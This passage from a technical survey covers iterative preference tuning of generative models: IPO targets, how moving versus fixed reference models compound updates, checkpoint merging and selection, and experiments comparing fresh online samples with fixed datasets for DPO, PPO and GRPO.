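Suppose the opponent gives answers A and B equally often, and A always beats B. If an answer matched against itself counts as half a win, A wins 75% of the time and B wins 25%. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by $\tau = 0.1$ gives the target gap of 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, a certain win requires an infinite difference in reward. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes a small artificial experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

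IPO sets the same target for every pair, even when the two scores are almost equal. If the reward model outputs the probability that one output is better than the other, training could use that probability as the label instead of treating the preferred output as the certain winner. CLAP outputs a cosine similarity, which would first have to be converted into a probability.

Because its target is fixed, IPO may also leave the loser ahead. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that this happens when the reference model favours the loser by more than the target. If the loser's log-probability starts 8 higher than the winner's, a target of 5 still leaves it 3 higher. IPO also controls only the gap between the two log-probabilities. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes, it does not keep each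 output's probability close to the reference model's, so both can still fall, and the winner may still need an anchor.

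## What each checkpoint does between rounds

Each round of training produces a new checkpoint. In the next round, this checkpoint can generate the new outputs, supply the starting weights for training, and serve as the reference model in the preference loss. Some systems also use it to judge the outputs or to generate other outputs to compare them against. A developer can assign each of these roles to a different checkpoint.

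### Four roles, assigned in different ways

TangoFlux gives its newest checkpoint the first three roles. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, do the same with a Korean text-to-speech model, which they train for three rounds, each on 200 new human-labelled pairs. Peng and Zhang (2026), in *HarmoniDPO*, train a model that generates sound for silent video and replace the reference model at the end of every epoch.

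Dong and colleagues generate samples with the newest checkpoint and start the next round from it, but their reference is always the model from before preference training. Earlier projects had also restarted training from that model in every round. Continuing from the newest checkpoint instead halved the training time, and Dong and colleagues saw no loss of performance.

In Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023), the most recent model generated several answers per prompt and a reward model picked the best one for fine-tuning, but each new version started again from the base model. Only the largest model (70 billion parameters) generated samples, and the smaller ones trained on its answers. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) goes further in using the loop to produce data. It collects best-of-32 responses over several rounds, then fine-tunes the starting checkpoint on them, so the final model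 keeps none of the intermediate weights.

| System | Generates samples | Starts the next round | Reference model | Old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux | Newest | Newest | Newest | Not reused |
| Shin and colleagues | Newest | Newest | Newest | Not reused |
| Peng and Zhang | Newest | Newest | Replaced every epoch | Not reused |
| Dong and colleagues | Newest | Newest | Model before preference training | All pairs kept |
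| *Llama 2*, later versions | Newest 70B model | Base model | None when fine-tuning on the best samples | Best samples from all rounds |
| *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* | Newest | Starting checkpoint, for the final model | None in the sampling rounds | Samples from all rounds |

More than one checkpoint can generate samples. Dong and colleagues report that Anthropic got more varied responses by sampling from checkpoints saved at different points in a training run. The best sampling temperature can also change as training proceeds, so Meta had to readjust it between versions of Llama 2. For one version that had been through preference training, the best of 10 to 100 samples had the highest reward when the temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3.

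In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, described earlier, the newest checkpoint is also the judge, so the scoring standard changes every round. A rise in average score between rounds could therefore come from better responses or a more lenient judge. In an experiment in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), the original model writes the losing response in every pair, and a later checkpoint writes the winning one.

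### What a moving reference adds up to

Of the four roles, the reference has the clearest effect on how far the generator can move. For a reward $r$, the best generator is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. With a moving reference, round $k$ uses the previous checkpoint $\pi_{k-1}$ as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If every round reaches its optimum,

$$\pi_k\;\propto\;\pi_{k-1}\,e^{r/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{k-2}\,e^{2r/\beta}\;\propto\;\cdots\;\propto\;\pi_0\,e^{kr/\beta}$$

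When each round uses the previous checkpoint as its reference, $k$ rounds produce the same generator as a single round with coefficient $\beta/k$. With a fixed reference, the optimum is $\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$ in every round, so later rounds can only bring the generator closer to it.

Suppose a prompt has two equally likely outputs whose rewards differ by $\beta$. One round multiplies the odds of the higher-reward output by $e$, about 2.7, which raises its probability to 0.73. With a moving reference, each later round multiplies the odds by $e$ again. The table also includes two compromises that form the reference by averaging the log-probabilities of several checkpoints.

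| Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Halfway between the starting model and the newest checkpoint | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Equal average of all checkpoints so far | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Newest checkpoint | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | Above 0.999 |

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses reference models that give a share $\alpha$ to the newest checkpoint and the rest to the starting model. In the two-output example, the effect of the reward grows towards $1/(1-\alpha)$ times that of a single round. This limit is twice the single-round effect at $\alpha=0.5$ and ten times at $\alpha=0.9$. Keeping any fixed share of the starting model therefore limits the reward's effect, but the limit may be too loose to matter.

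The factor of $k$ also follows from how the KL penalty grows. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the standard approximation for a small change $\delta$ in the weights:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta$$

The matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each weight. Because the penalty grows with the square of the change, splitting one large step into $k$ equal steps and resetting the reference before each one divides the total penalty by $k$. With a reference that is updated each round, the penalty therefore limits how far the generator moves in that round, rather than how far it moves overall, as it would with a fixed reference.

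The derivation assumes that the reward stays the same, the samples cover every relevant output, and each round reaches its optimum. The last assumption fails when a scorer always picks the same winner, but moving the reference still has an effect in that case. Suppose one round of plain gradient descent raises the number inside the sigmoid to 3 for a typical pair. Two more rounds on similar pairs raise it only to about 4.1 if the reference is fixed, because of the logarithmic growth described earlier. If the reference moves, each round starts from zero and adds 3, so the total separation from the starting model is 9 after three rounds.

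Scoring errors add up over rounds just as real improvements do. If an artefact raises the reward by half of $\beta$, one round at the optimum makes outputs with the artefact 1.6 times as likely relative to otherwise equal outputs. Three rounds with a moving reference make them 4.5 times as likely.

A moving reference causes a different problem when preferences are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a symmetric three-output example, IPO with a fully moving reference never settles unless it starts exactly at the balance point. Drawing a larger share of samples from the newest checkpoint makes the cycling worse. Circular preferences can arise only when the judge compares outputs in pairs.

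They also repeated the update 3,000 times on small tables of preferences derived from human ratings. Giving the newest checkpoint a larger share of the reference concentrated probability more on one response when preferences were consistent, and made the probabilities swing more when preferences were circular. Each calculation used four responses and involved no language model training.

### Fixed and moving references in experiments

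*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) tested updating the reference model during training on fixed preference datasets. One version replaced the reference with the current generator after a set number of steps. The other blended a share of the generator's weights into the reference after every step. With a share of 60% or 80%, the reference trails the generator by only a step or two, so it does little to constrain the generator.

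The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

| Reference during DPO | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.5% | 24.9% |
| Fixed | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| 80% of the generator blended in after every step | 27.3% | 43.5% |
| Replaced every 32 steps | 27.7% | 42.8% |

The scores for the fixed reference come from another group's paper, whose setup Gorbatovski and colleagues reproduced, so small differences could come from training details. The improvement for the base version is probably too large to explain this way. The instruct version's improvement nearly disappears on Arena-Hard, another benchmark, where it scores 32.6% with a fixed reference and 34.7% and 32.4% with the two moving ones.

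Results on Pythia, an older family of models, are mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the update settings using the smallest model (2.8 billion parameters) and applied them to the larger ones. On the smallest model, moving references beat fixed ones in all four DPO comparisons. On the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, moving references did better in four comparisons and worse in four.

Comparing the two kinds of reference at the same $\beta$ favours the moving one if the fixed penalty was too strong. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore also trained the smallest model with a range of $\beta$ values and compared quality at equal KL divergence from the starting model. When the divergence was large, GPT-4 rated models trained with a moving reference higher on 150 test prompts. In the idealised derivation, a moving reference and a smaller $\beta$ lead to the same generator, so this advantage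 must come from how training proceeds in practice.

Their explanation is that the DPO loss flattens as the gap between winner and loser grows. If training has started to lower the probability of both responses, the flat loss makes this hard to reverse, and replacing the reference restores the loss's slope. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) makes a related argument for a model that handles images and text. When the fixed reference gives the winner a tiny probability, the measured gap can become so large that the generator stops learning from the pair.

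The same reset can do harm when training repeats the same pairs many times, as in TangoFlux's reused-pairs experiment, where quality declined after the second round. A flat loss can mean that the generator is stuck or that it has already learned what it can from the pairs.

Roe and colleagues tested whether repeated DPO strengthens an existing tendency. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait, such as superstitious optimism, then ran several rounds of DPO, always treating the later checkpoint's response as the winner. When each round used the previous checkpoint as both its starting point and its reference, the trait grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme. When each round used the original model for both, the trait mostly stayed constant or faded. It grew in only one configuration, where it stopped growing after the second round.

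This result is consistent with effects adding up under a moving reference, but the experiment changed the reference and the starting weights together, so it can't separate their effects. Winners and losers came independently from two models, so the formula from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* applies. At $\beta=0.1$, one of the values used in the experiment, the formula predicts that the trait should grow even when each round restarts from the original model. It usually didn't, which suggests that training stopped well short of the optimum and that the number of training steps limited each round more than $\beta$ did.

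### Merging checkpoints along the way: TPMM-DPO

A reference made from several checkpoints can move more slowly than the generator. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, build one by averaging the weights of all the checkpoints so far, including the starting model:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}=\sum_{t}\alpha_t\,\theta^{(t)},\qquad \alpha_t\ge 0,\qquad \sum_t\alpha_t=1$$

Between rounds, every checkpoint stays frozen and training adjusts only its share $\alpha_t$ of the merged model, which adds one trainable number per checkpoint. The loss is lower when the merged model gives winners a higher probability than losers, and a second term discourages putting all the weight on one checkpoint.

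Fu and Xue tested the method on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using 12,000 training examples from Anthropic's dataset of helpful conversations. After each of three rounds, the generator produced new responses, a 13-billion-parameter reward model called UltraRM ranked them, and Fu and Xue randomly flipped some of the labels. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's responses to those of the starting model. The first round is the same for both methods because the starting model is the only reference available.

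| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Newest as reference: round 2 | Round 3 | Merged reference: round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 48.5% | 46.4% |

With no flipped labels, the ordinary loop improved in all three rounds. With 10% or 30% flipped, it peaked in the second round, but kept improving when the reference was merged. Fu and Xue attribute the decline to label errors that build up through the reference. That can't fully explain why merging helps, since it also added 6.9 points with no flipped labels.

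Learning the shares seems to help. With 10% of labels flipped, an equal average of the checkpoints reached a win rate of 63.7% after three rounds, about halfway between the ordinary loop and the full method. Without the term that spreads the shares out, the shares tended to collapse onto a single checkpoint, and the win rate was 63.0%. On 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a different dataset, the full method reached 58.7%, the equal average 57.2% and the ordinary loop 51.1%.

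An average that includes the starting model stays closer to it than the newest checkpoint does. A fixed reference or a larger $\beta$ would be simpler and might also have prevented some of the decline, but Fu and Xue did not test either. A version of DPO that corrects for flipped labels also did well, at 65.9%. Fu and Xue also report higher scores from UltraRM, but these are weaker evidence because UltraRM ranked the training pairs as well.

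### What gets lost between rounds

A generator can improve on average while losing a particular ability. The third version of Llama 2's chat model, which Meta trained only on samples from the second, was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. For later versions, Meta added the best samples from all previous rounds. Meta says this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance. *Llama 2* gives no figures for this, and Meta noticed the rhyming problem by reading outputs.

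Each version started from the base model, so the third version's loss of rhyming ability must have come through the training data rather than from the second version's weights. Perhaps the second version's samples contained fewer good rhymes. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint therefore doesn't protect an ability that the new samples no longer show.

The scorer can also fail to penalise the loss of an ability. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports that a chatbot trained to call itself ChatGLM began to call itself "an AI assistant" after reinforcement learning. The chatbot's developers suggest that the reward model may have failed to detect such a fine distinction, or that the two training stages used different kinds of data. They propose adding ordinary next-token training to the objective, which works like the anchor terms described earlier. The anchor data needs to include examples of the ability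 at risk, because the winning responses generated in the loop may not contain any.

Keeping old preference pairs is another protection. Dong and colleagues pool the pairs from all earlier rounds, while other recipes replay only a sample. Updating the reference model restores old pairs to full weight, so pooling suits a fixed reference better. A loop that updates its reference should probably replay old pairs sparingly.

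Averaging weights across checkpoints can preserve some of the model's earlier abilities without using old data. *EMAgnet* (2026) reviews earlier work in which averages of checkpoints from one training run, or of separately fine-tuned models, often performed better on new data than a single model. A common form is the exponential moving average, which blends in a small share of the newest weights at each step. With a share of 1%, it lags about 100 steps behind. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses such an average as the reference model in reinforcement learning. Even a slow average eventually follows the generator, so it smooths the generator's path without limiting how far it moves in total.

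Averaging can also produce the starting point for the next round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the rule

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

where $\theta_{k-1}$ is the checkpoint at the end of the previous round. Setting $\eta=1$ gives the usual practice of continuing from it, and a smaller value undoes part of each round. In their reinforcement learning experiments, averaging improved the results steadily over four rounds but could not rescue runs that had badly over-optimised, and restarting from the first model was more robust.

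### Choosing the best checkpoint

The last checkpoint is not always the best one to keep. TangoFlux passes on the checkpoint from the last epoch of each round, while Dong and colleagues use a validation set to choose which round's model to release. Shin and colleagues' results show why the choice of checkpoint matters. They used Elo scores from listeners, who chose the more natural-sounding clip in each pair, and the share of characters a speech recogniser got wrong.

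| Checkpoint | Elo score | Character errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1150 | 2.9% |
| Round 1 | 1097 | 5.8% |
| Round 2 | 1190 | 3.6% |
| Round 3 | 1064 | 3.3% |

Listeners liked the second checkpoint best and the third least, although the third had fewer character errors than the second. A developer who chose among the trained checkpoints by character errors would have released one that listeners liked less than the second. The listeners cast 596 votes across nine systems, or about 130 per system, so the difference between two systems' scores has a standard error of roughly 40 points. The drop in score from round 2 to round 3 is probably real, but the second checkpoint's lead over the starting model could be chance.

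Shin and colleagues suggest that the gains stopped because later pairs differed less, so the model learned less from them. That could explain a plateau but not a fall of 126 points. Overfitting is at least as likely, since each round used only 200 pairs, with no replay and a moving reference.

Selection works best with a measure not used in training, because checkpoints that have learned to exploit the proxy reward will score higher on it. Meta had both the new and the previous version of Llama 2 generate answers for the next batch of human comparisons. The annotators' choices then showed whether the new version had become worse, without requiring extra comparisons.

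## Fresh samples compared with a fixed dataset

Generating and scoring new outputs takes up much of the online loop's computing time, and offline training avoids this work. The extra computation is worthwhile only if training on the newest checkpoint's outputs produces a better generator than training on a fixed dataset. Many comparisons can't show whether it does, because the online loop also used more data, different prompts or a scorer trained on extra human labels. In TangoFlux's comparison of new and reused clips, for example, the generator trained on new clips was also trained on five times as many pairs.

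### A controlled comparison

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used T5 language models and four public sets of human comparisons: OpenAI's summarisation dataset, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter model on the human comparisons, then relabelled every pair with this "gold judge", whose choices they treated as the truth.

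The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter generator directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs first trained a proxy of the same size on those pairs. The generator then wrote two responses to each prompt at every training step, and the proxy picked the winner. Both kinds of run used the IPO loss, with the starting model as a fixed reference.

Tang and colleagues used the gold judge to compare each trained generator with a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts. The opponent was hard to beat because it had been trained online with the gold judge as scorer. They plotted win rate against KL divergence from the starting model so that they could compare generators that had moved equally far from it. The plots do not account for the extra computation that online training requires.

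On all four tasks, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew, the usual sign of over-optimisation. Online training reached a higher peak on every task and generally did better at the same divergence, with the largest differences on summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning is unlikely to explain this advantage, because the offline curves pool runs with several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while the online runs used a single setting that earlier work had tuned on the summarisation task.

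This result would be expected in most reinforcement learning, because a system that acts in its environment receives true rewards that a fixed dataset may lack. Here, the proxy's only information about the gold judge's preferences came from the same pairs that the offline generator trained on. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the label-flipping experiment described earlier, make this point using the data processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing data cannot add information to it. Neither the generator's new responses nor the proxy's labels add information about preferences, so the online advantage must come from how training uses the existing information.

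### Five possible explanations

Tang and colleagues first tested whether online training performs better because it covers a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run and used the pairs as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, since the starting weights and the updates are the same. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage of online training disappeared on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, Chatbot Arena, training on the shuffled pairs came close to online training.

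The range of responses was identical in both cases, so coverage alone can't explain the difference. Online training probably helps because it corrects the generator's current mistakes. If the generator drifts towards a bad kind of response, such responses soon appear in its samples and start losing comparisons. Training on shuffled data corrects the mistakes of the run that produced the data, which differ from the generator's own. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that samples can be slightly out of date.

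The second test concerned data quality. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs with the final online model, had the gold judge label them, and trained the starting model on them offline. The starting model improved only slightly, even though these responses were far better than the ones it usually wrote. The researchers point out that, under existing theory, the trained model should be better than the one that wrote the data. They suspect that this prediction fails because the theory assumes the data cover every possible response. The form of the data may also matter, because each pair compares one good response with another and the loss does not indicate that both are better than the starting model's own.

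Tang and colleagues then varied which checkpoints wrote the two responses in each pair. Pairing a response from the starting model with one from step 800 of online training worked better than pairing responses from steps 800 and 4,000. The original datasets were also hard to beat, probably because the starting model had been fine-tuned on responses from them. A useful fixed dataset therefore seems to need at least one response per pair that resembles what the generator already writes. A large difference in quality between the two responses did not help by itself.

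The third explanation was that offline generators, judged by their implicit rewards, are worse than a separate proxy at telling winners from losers. The proxy was more accurate, classifying 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while offline generators classified 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. But online generators classified slightly under half of the dataset's pairs correctly and still wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little relation to response quality.

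Tang and colleagues attribute this to the changing data in online training. As soon as the generator begins to separate the winners from the losers in one batch, its outputs change, and so does the next batch. The generator never becomes good at classifying any fixed set, but each update shifts probability towards the better of the responses it currently writes. Offline training can raise classification accuracy without causing this shift. The winners' log-probabilities fell in every kind of run, and fell furthest offline, where training made winners unlikely and losers even less likely.

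The fourth test replaced the IPO loss with ordinary fine-tuning on the winner of each pair. Online training still did better on two of the three tasks tested. With this loss, shuffled online data did about as well as true online training. The order of the data may therefore matter mainly when the loss also lowers the loser's probability. Lowering the probability of a response that the generator no longer writes accomplishes little and can have side effects on other responses.

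The last test used larger generators, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, on the same three tasks. The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as the generators grew, and Tang and colleagues could not tell whether it would close. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed faster on two of the tasks. Even the largest generator is small by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence of the gap's size in frontier models.

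### What theory adds

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a mathematical reason why offline training can fail. They define global coverage as a limit $C$ on how much more probable any generator can make a response than the reference model does:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C\qquad\text{for every generator }\pi$$

Local coverage requires such a limit only for generators within a given KL divergence of the reference. Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO and IPO need global coverage to be sure of reaching the best generator, whereas local coverage is enough for online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

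Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset compares only A with B. The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so a generator could put 90% of its probability on C without changing that ratio or the loss. If the reference model gave C a probability of 1 in 10,000, the generator's KL divergence from it would be about 8. An online method would soon sample C, and C's reward and KL penalty would then both affect the update.

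The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the reference model generated the responses in the dataset. Global coverage is hard to satisfy for language because the number of possible responses is enormous. Local coverage can also be hard to satisfy because $C$ can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence. Song and colleagues leave methods that collect new preference labels to future work, so the theorem does not directly cover iterative DPO.

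Song and colleagues' theory is compatible with the shuffling experiment, because the shuffled data covered the responses generated in the online run but not necessarily those the offline generator drifted towards. They also propose a hybrid method, HyPO, which trains on fixed preference pairs with DPO and uses fresh, unlabelled samples only to compute a KL penalty. HyPO beat DPO on summarisation and on general chat benchmarks. Some of the benefit of fresh samples may therefore come from limiting the generator's drift, which requires no scorer.

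*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* approaches the question through the gradient. For one small training step, it derives how much the log-ratio $h_\theta(y)$ between the generator and the reference changes:

$$\Delta h_\theta(y)\;\propto\;p(y)\,\big[P(y\text{ wins})-P_\theta(y\text{ wins})\big]$$

Here $p(y)$ is how often the response appears in the training pairs, and the bracket is the difference between its true chance of winning and the chance that the generator implies. The full formula also includes the learning rate and the response's sensitivity to the weights. All else being equal, a response that appears in one pair in 1,000 gets a tenth as much push as one that appears in one pair in 100, and a response that never appears gets none. As the generator changes, fewer of the responses it writes appear in a fixed dataset, while fresh sampling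 keeps them in the data.

The derivation assumes Bradley–Terry labels from the true reward and treats each response separately. In a real network, responses share weights, so training on one also changes the probability of similar ones. The analysis also proves that, in a simplified model, online DPO converges and more frequent high-quality responses strengthen the gradient. It recommends adding such responses to the data. That advice has limits, because in the experiment with pairs from the final online model, excellent responses helped little when they were far from the generator's own outputs.

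Song and colleagues' theorem also applies when the proxy learned from the same pairs as the offline generator. They attribute the online advantage to learning a separate reward model and to using online samples for the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward model extracts preferences from the pairs more reliably than a generator does. When they trained both on randomly flipped labels, the generator, acting as an implicit reward model, memorised the labels completely, while the explicit reward model stayed at chance. A generator trained directly on human labels can therefore fit their noise, whereas in the online loop it learns from a proxy that has averaged out some of it.

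They support this with a bound on the error of a learned preference model. The bound shrinks as the number of pairs increases and grows with the variety of functions the model can represent. It assumes a finite set of functions that includes the true one, so it does not give realistic error rates for neural networks. A better-generalising proxy can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues used the same proxy to label their shuffled data, and training on that data usually did worse than online training.

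### How fresh the samples must be

Lanchantin and colleagues measured the effect of stale samples by changing how often the sampler received the newest weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, where a program compared each answer with the known solution, and on chat, where an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Athene scored the responses. Their offline runs used samples from the starting model and labels from the same source as the online runs, so the comparison isolates the effect of freshness better than most.

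In the next table, the Math500 column shows the percentage of correct answers after training on mathematics. The other two columns show results after training on chat, with GPT-4o as the judge. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are length-adjusted.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, sampler updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | Too unstable | Too unstable |
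| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 steps | Not tested | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every step | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, every step | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, updating the sampler every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. Chat was more sensitive to the update interval. Updating every 10 steps nearly matched fully online training on AlpacaEval 2 but was about 7 points behind on Arena-Hard. Training with an interval of 100 was too unstable at the settings used for chat. The chat runs had only 1,000 prompts, so 32 steps covered the whole set, and an interval of 100 meant repeating the prompts about three times before any new sampling.

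The number of updates is only a rough guide to staleness, because the learning rate and batch size determine how far the generator moves in each one. A round of TangoFlux has about 3,300 updates, far more than any interval in this experiment, but its samples are not necessarily 33 times as stale.

Fresh samples also seem to reduce the need for an anchor term. Lanchantin and colleagues added one to the mathematics runs and saw no benefit. They attribute this to the fact that the log-probabilities of the winning responses had barely fallen.

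In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on summarisation, with a learned reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold judge. In each cycle, their smallest generator, with 410 million parameters, produced enough samples for $N$ updates and then trained on them. At $N=1$ every sample was fresh. At $N=64$ the sampler received new weights only every 64 updates, so the samples for a run of 256 updates came from just four versions of the generator.

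With PPO, the win rate fell as $N$ increased, although $N=2$ was about as good as $N=1$. At any given KL divergence, however, the win rate was about the same for every $N$, so stale samples slowed PPO's progress without changing the trade-off between quality and drift. Tang and colleagues' fully offline runs had a worse trade-off.

Stale samples harmed online DPO less than PPO, and online DPO was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N=64$. Using a larger generator also reduced the harm, and with 2.8 billion parameters even the result at $N=64$ was close to the best. Using a larger reward model did not have this effect.

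Because training still works with slightly stale samples, it can run asynchronously, with some processors generating the next batch while others train on the previous one. Noukhovitch and colleagues used samples one step old to train a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B. Its win rate against human-written answers was 57.2%, the same as with ordinary online DPO, and training took 38% less time. Both versions used the same fast generation software, so the speedup came from running generation and training at the same time. On school mathematics, asynchronous training of a smaller model took 41% less time, and the model got 52.6% of answers right, compared with 52.2% without asynchronous training.

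When training takes longer than generation, the processor that generates responses is idle part of the time. Noukhovitch and colleagues used that time to generate four responses per prompt instead of two, and paired the best with the worst. On summarisation, the 2.8-billion-parameter generator then reached the same win rate in half as many steps, but its KL divergence was higher.

### Comparison with PPO and GRPO

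PPO and GRPO are more sensitive to stale samples because they estimate the average reward of the current generator. If an older version wrote the samples, the estimate needs a correction, the importance weight:

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

Small changes in token probability compound over a long response. If the current generator gives every token in a 200-token response 1.02 times the probability the old one did, the response has a weight of about 52. A few such responses can dominate an update. PPO limits the problem by capping the ratio for each token. The DPO loss needs no such weights and can use pairs from any source, though Tang and colleagues' experiments show that some pairs are more useful than others.

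Newer reinforcement learning methods have made stale samples much less of a problem. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that training becomes unreliable when the effective sample size collapses, meaning that a handful of samples carry most of the weight. Their method lowers the learning rate when this happens and chooses the baseline that minimises noise in the update. It kept training stable on samples up to 128 steps old in mathematics and general reasoning.

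*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method designed for older samples matches or beats GRPO on competition mathematics and programming, and needs fewer samples. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) reports that another such method is faster and performs better than online DPO on tasks that include preference tuning. DPO's tolerance for older samples is therefore a smaller advantage than it was in 2024.

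When all the samples are fresh, DPO and GRPO produce similar results. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment, DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, GRPO scored 3.9 points higher with GPT-4o as the judge, but DPO scored 5.1 points higher with an older GPT-4 judge, so the ranking depends on the judge. Combining the two losses made no substantial difference on mathematics tasks.

DPO's practical advantage is that it takes less memory, because it trains on only two responses per prompt instead of a whole group. The loop still has to generate all the candidates, so DPO saves memory only in the training step.

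### Results over several rounds

Dong and colleagues' *RLHF Workflow* was an influential early demonstration of the loop on open models, and reported that iterative DPO outperformed offline DPO on chat benchmarks. Its reward model had learned from a large mixture of public preference datasets, so the benefit came partly from extra preference data. Zhang and colleagues raise the same issue about related work by Xiong and colleagues, whose scorer also learned from more data than an offline run would use. These results show that the full method works, but not how much of the gain came from fresh samples.

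Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, ran two multi-round experiments in mathematics, but only the first used a learned proxy. It began with Qwen2.5-7B and a scorer that rates each step of a solution and rates the whole solution by its lowest-rated step. After every round, the larger model DeepSeek-V3 marked new solutions, and the researchers used these marks to update the scorer.

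The average score on four tests was 56.7 before training, 62.7 after the first round and 65.8 after the third. The scorer also became better at finding errors. Each round added new marks from a stronger model as well as new samples, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The second experiment used known answers to label solutions as right or wrong. Six rounds on 8,000 questions raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five harder tests from 32.0 to 48.2. Tu and colleagues compared this result with other systems built on the same base model.

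| System | Training method | Average on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | Reinforcement learning, after supervised training | 46.0 |
| DPO-R1-Zero | Iterative DPO on 200,000 questions | 47.0 |
| PURE-VR | Reinforcement learning on 8,000 questions | 47.7 |
| Tu and colleagues | Iterative DPO on 8,000 questions | 48.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | Reinforcement learning on 8,000 questions | 48.8 |

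These averages are too close to rank the methods. One of the five tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds about 0.7 to a system's average, slightly more than SimpleRL-Zero's lead over iterative DPO.

The difference in computing resources is much clearer. SimpleRL-Zero trained for a day and a half on 32 H100 GPUs, and PURE-VR for a day on eight A100s. Tu and colleagues needed less than a day on four A800s, and estimate that one A800 would take three days. The systems ran on different hardware with different software, so DPO doesn't account for the whole difference.

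Progress had nearly stopped after three rounds. Tu and colleagues then raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, and finally to 1.2, to get more varied solutions. They report further gains, but still expect DPO to explore too little for long training runs.

Fresh samples help only if some are good enough to learn from, so the benefit also depends on the starting model. In a separate one-round test, DPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score by up to 7.3 points but Llama 3.1 8B's by only 1.1.

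Results on tasks with checkable answers are weak evidence for a loop with a learned proxy, because a program that compares final answers makes few mistakes however much the generator changes. The accuracy of Tang and colleagues' proxy fell steadily during online training as the generator's responses moved away from the pairs the proxy had learned from. The chat results in Lanchantin and colleagues' table are closer to the method described here, but online training with the learned reward also made responses longer and lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and mathematics together avoided that drop, giving a score of 57.3.

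### The case for a fixed dataset

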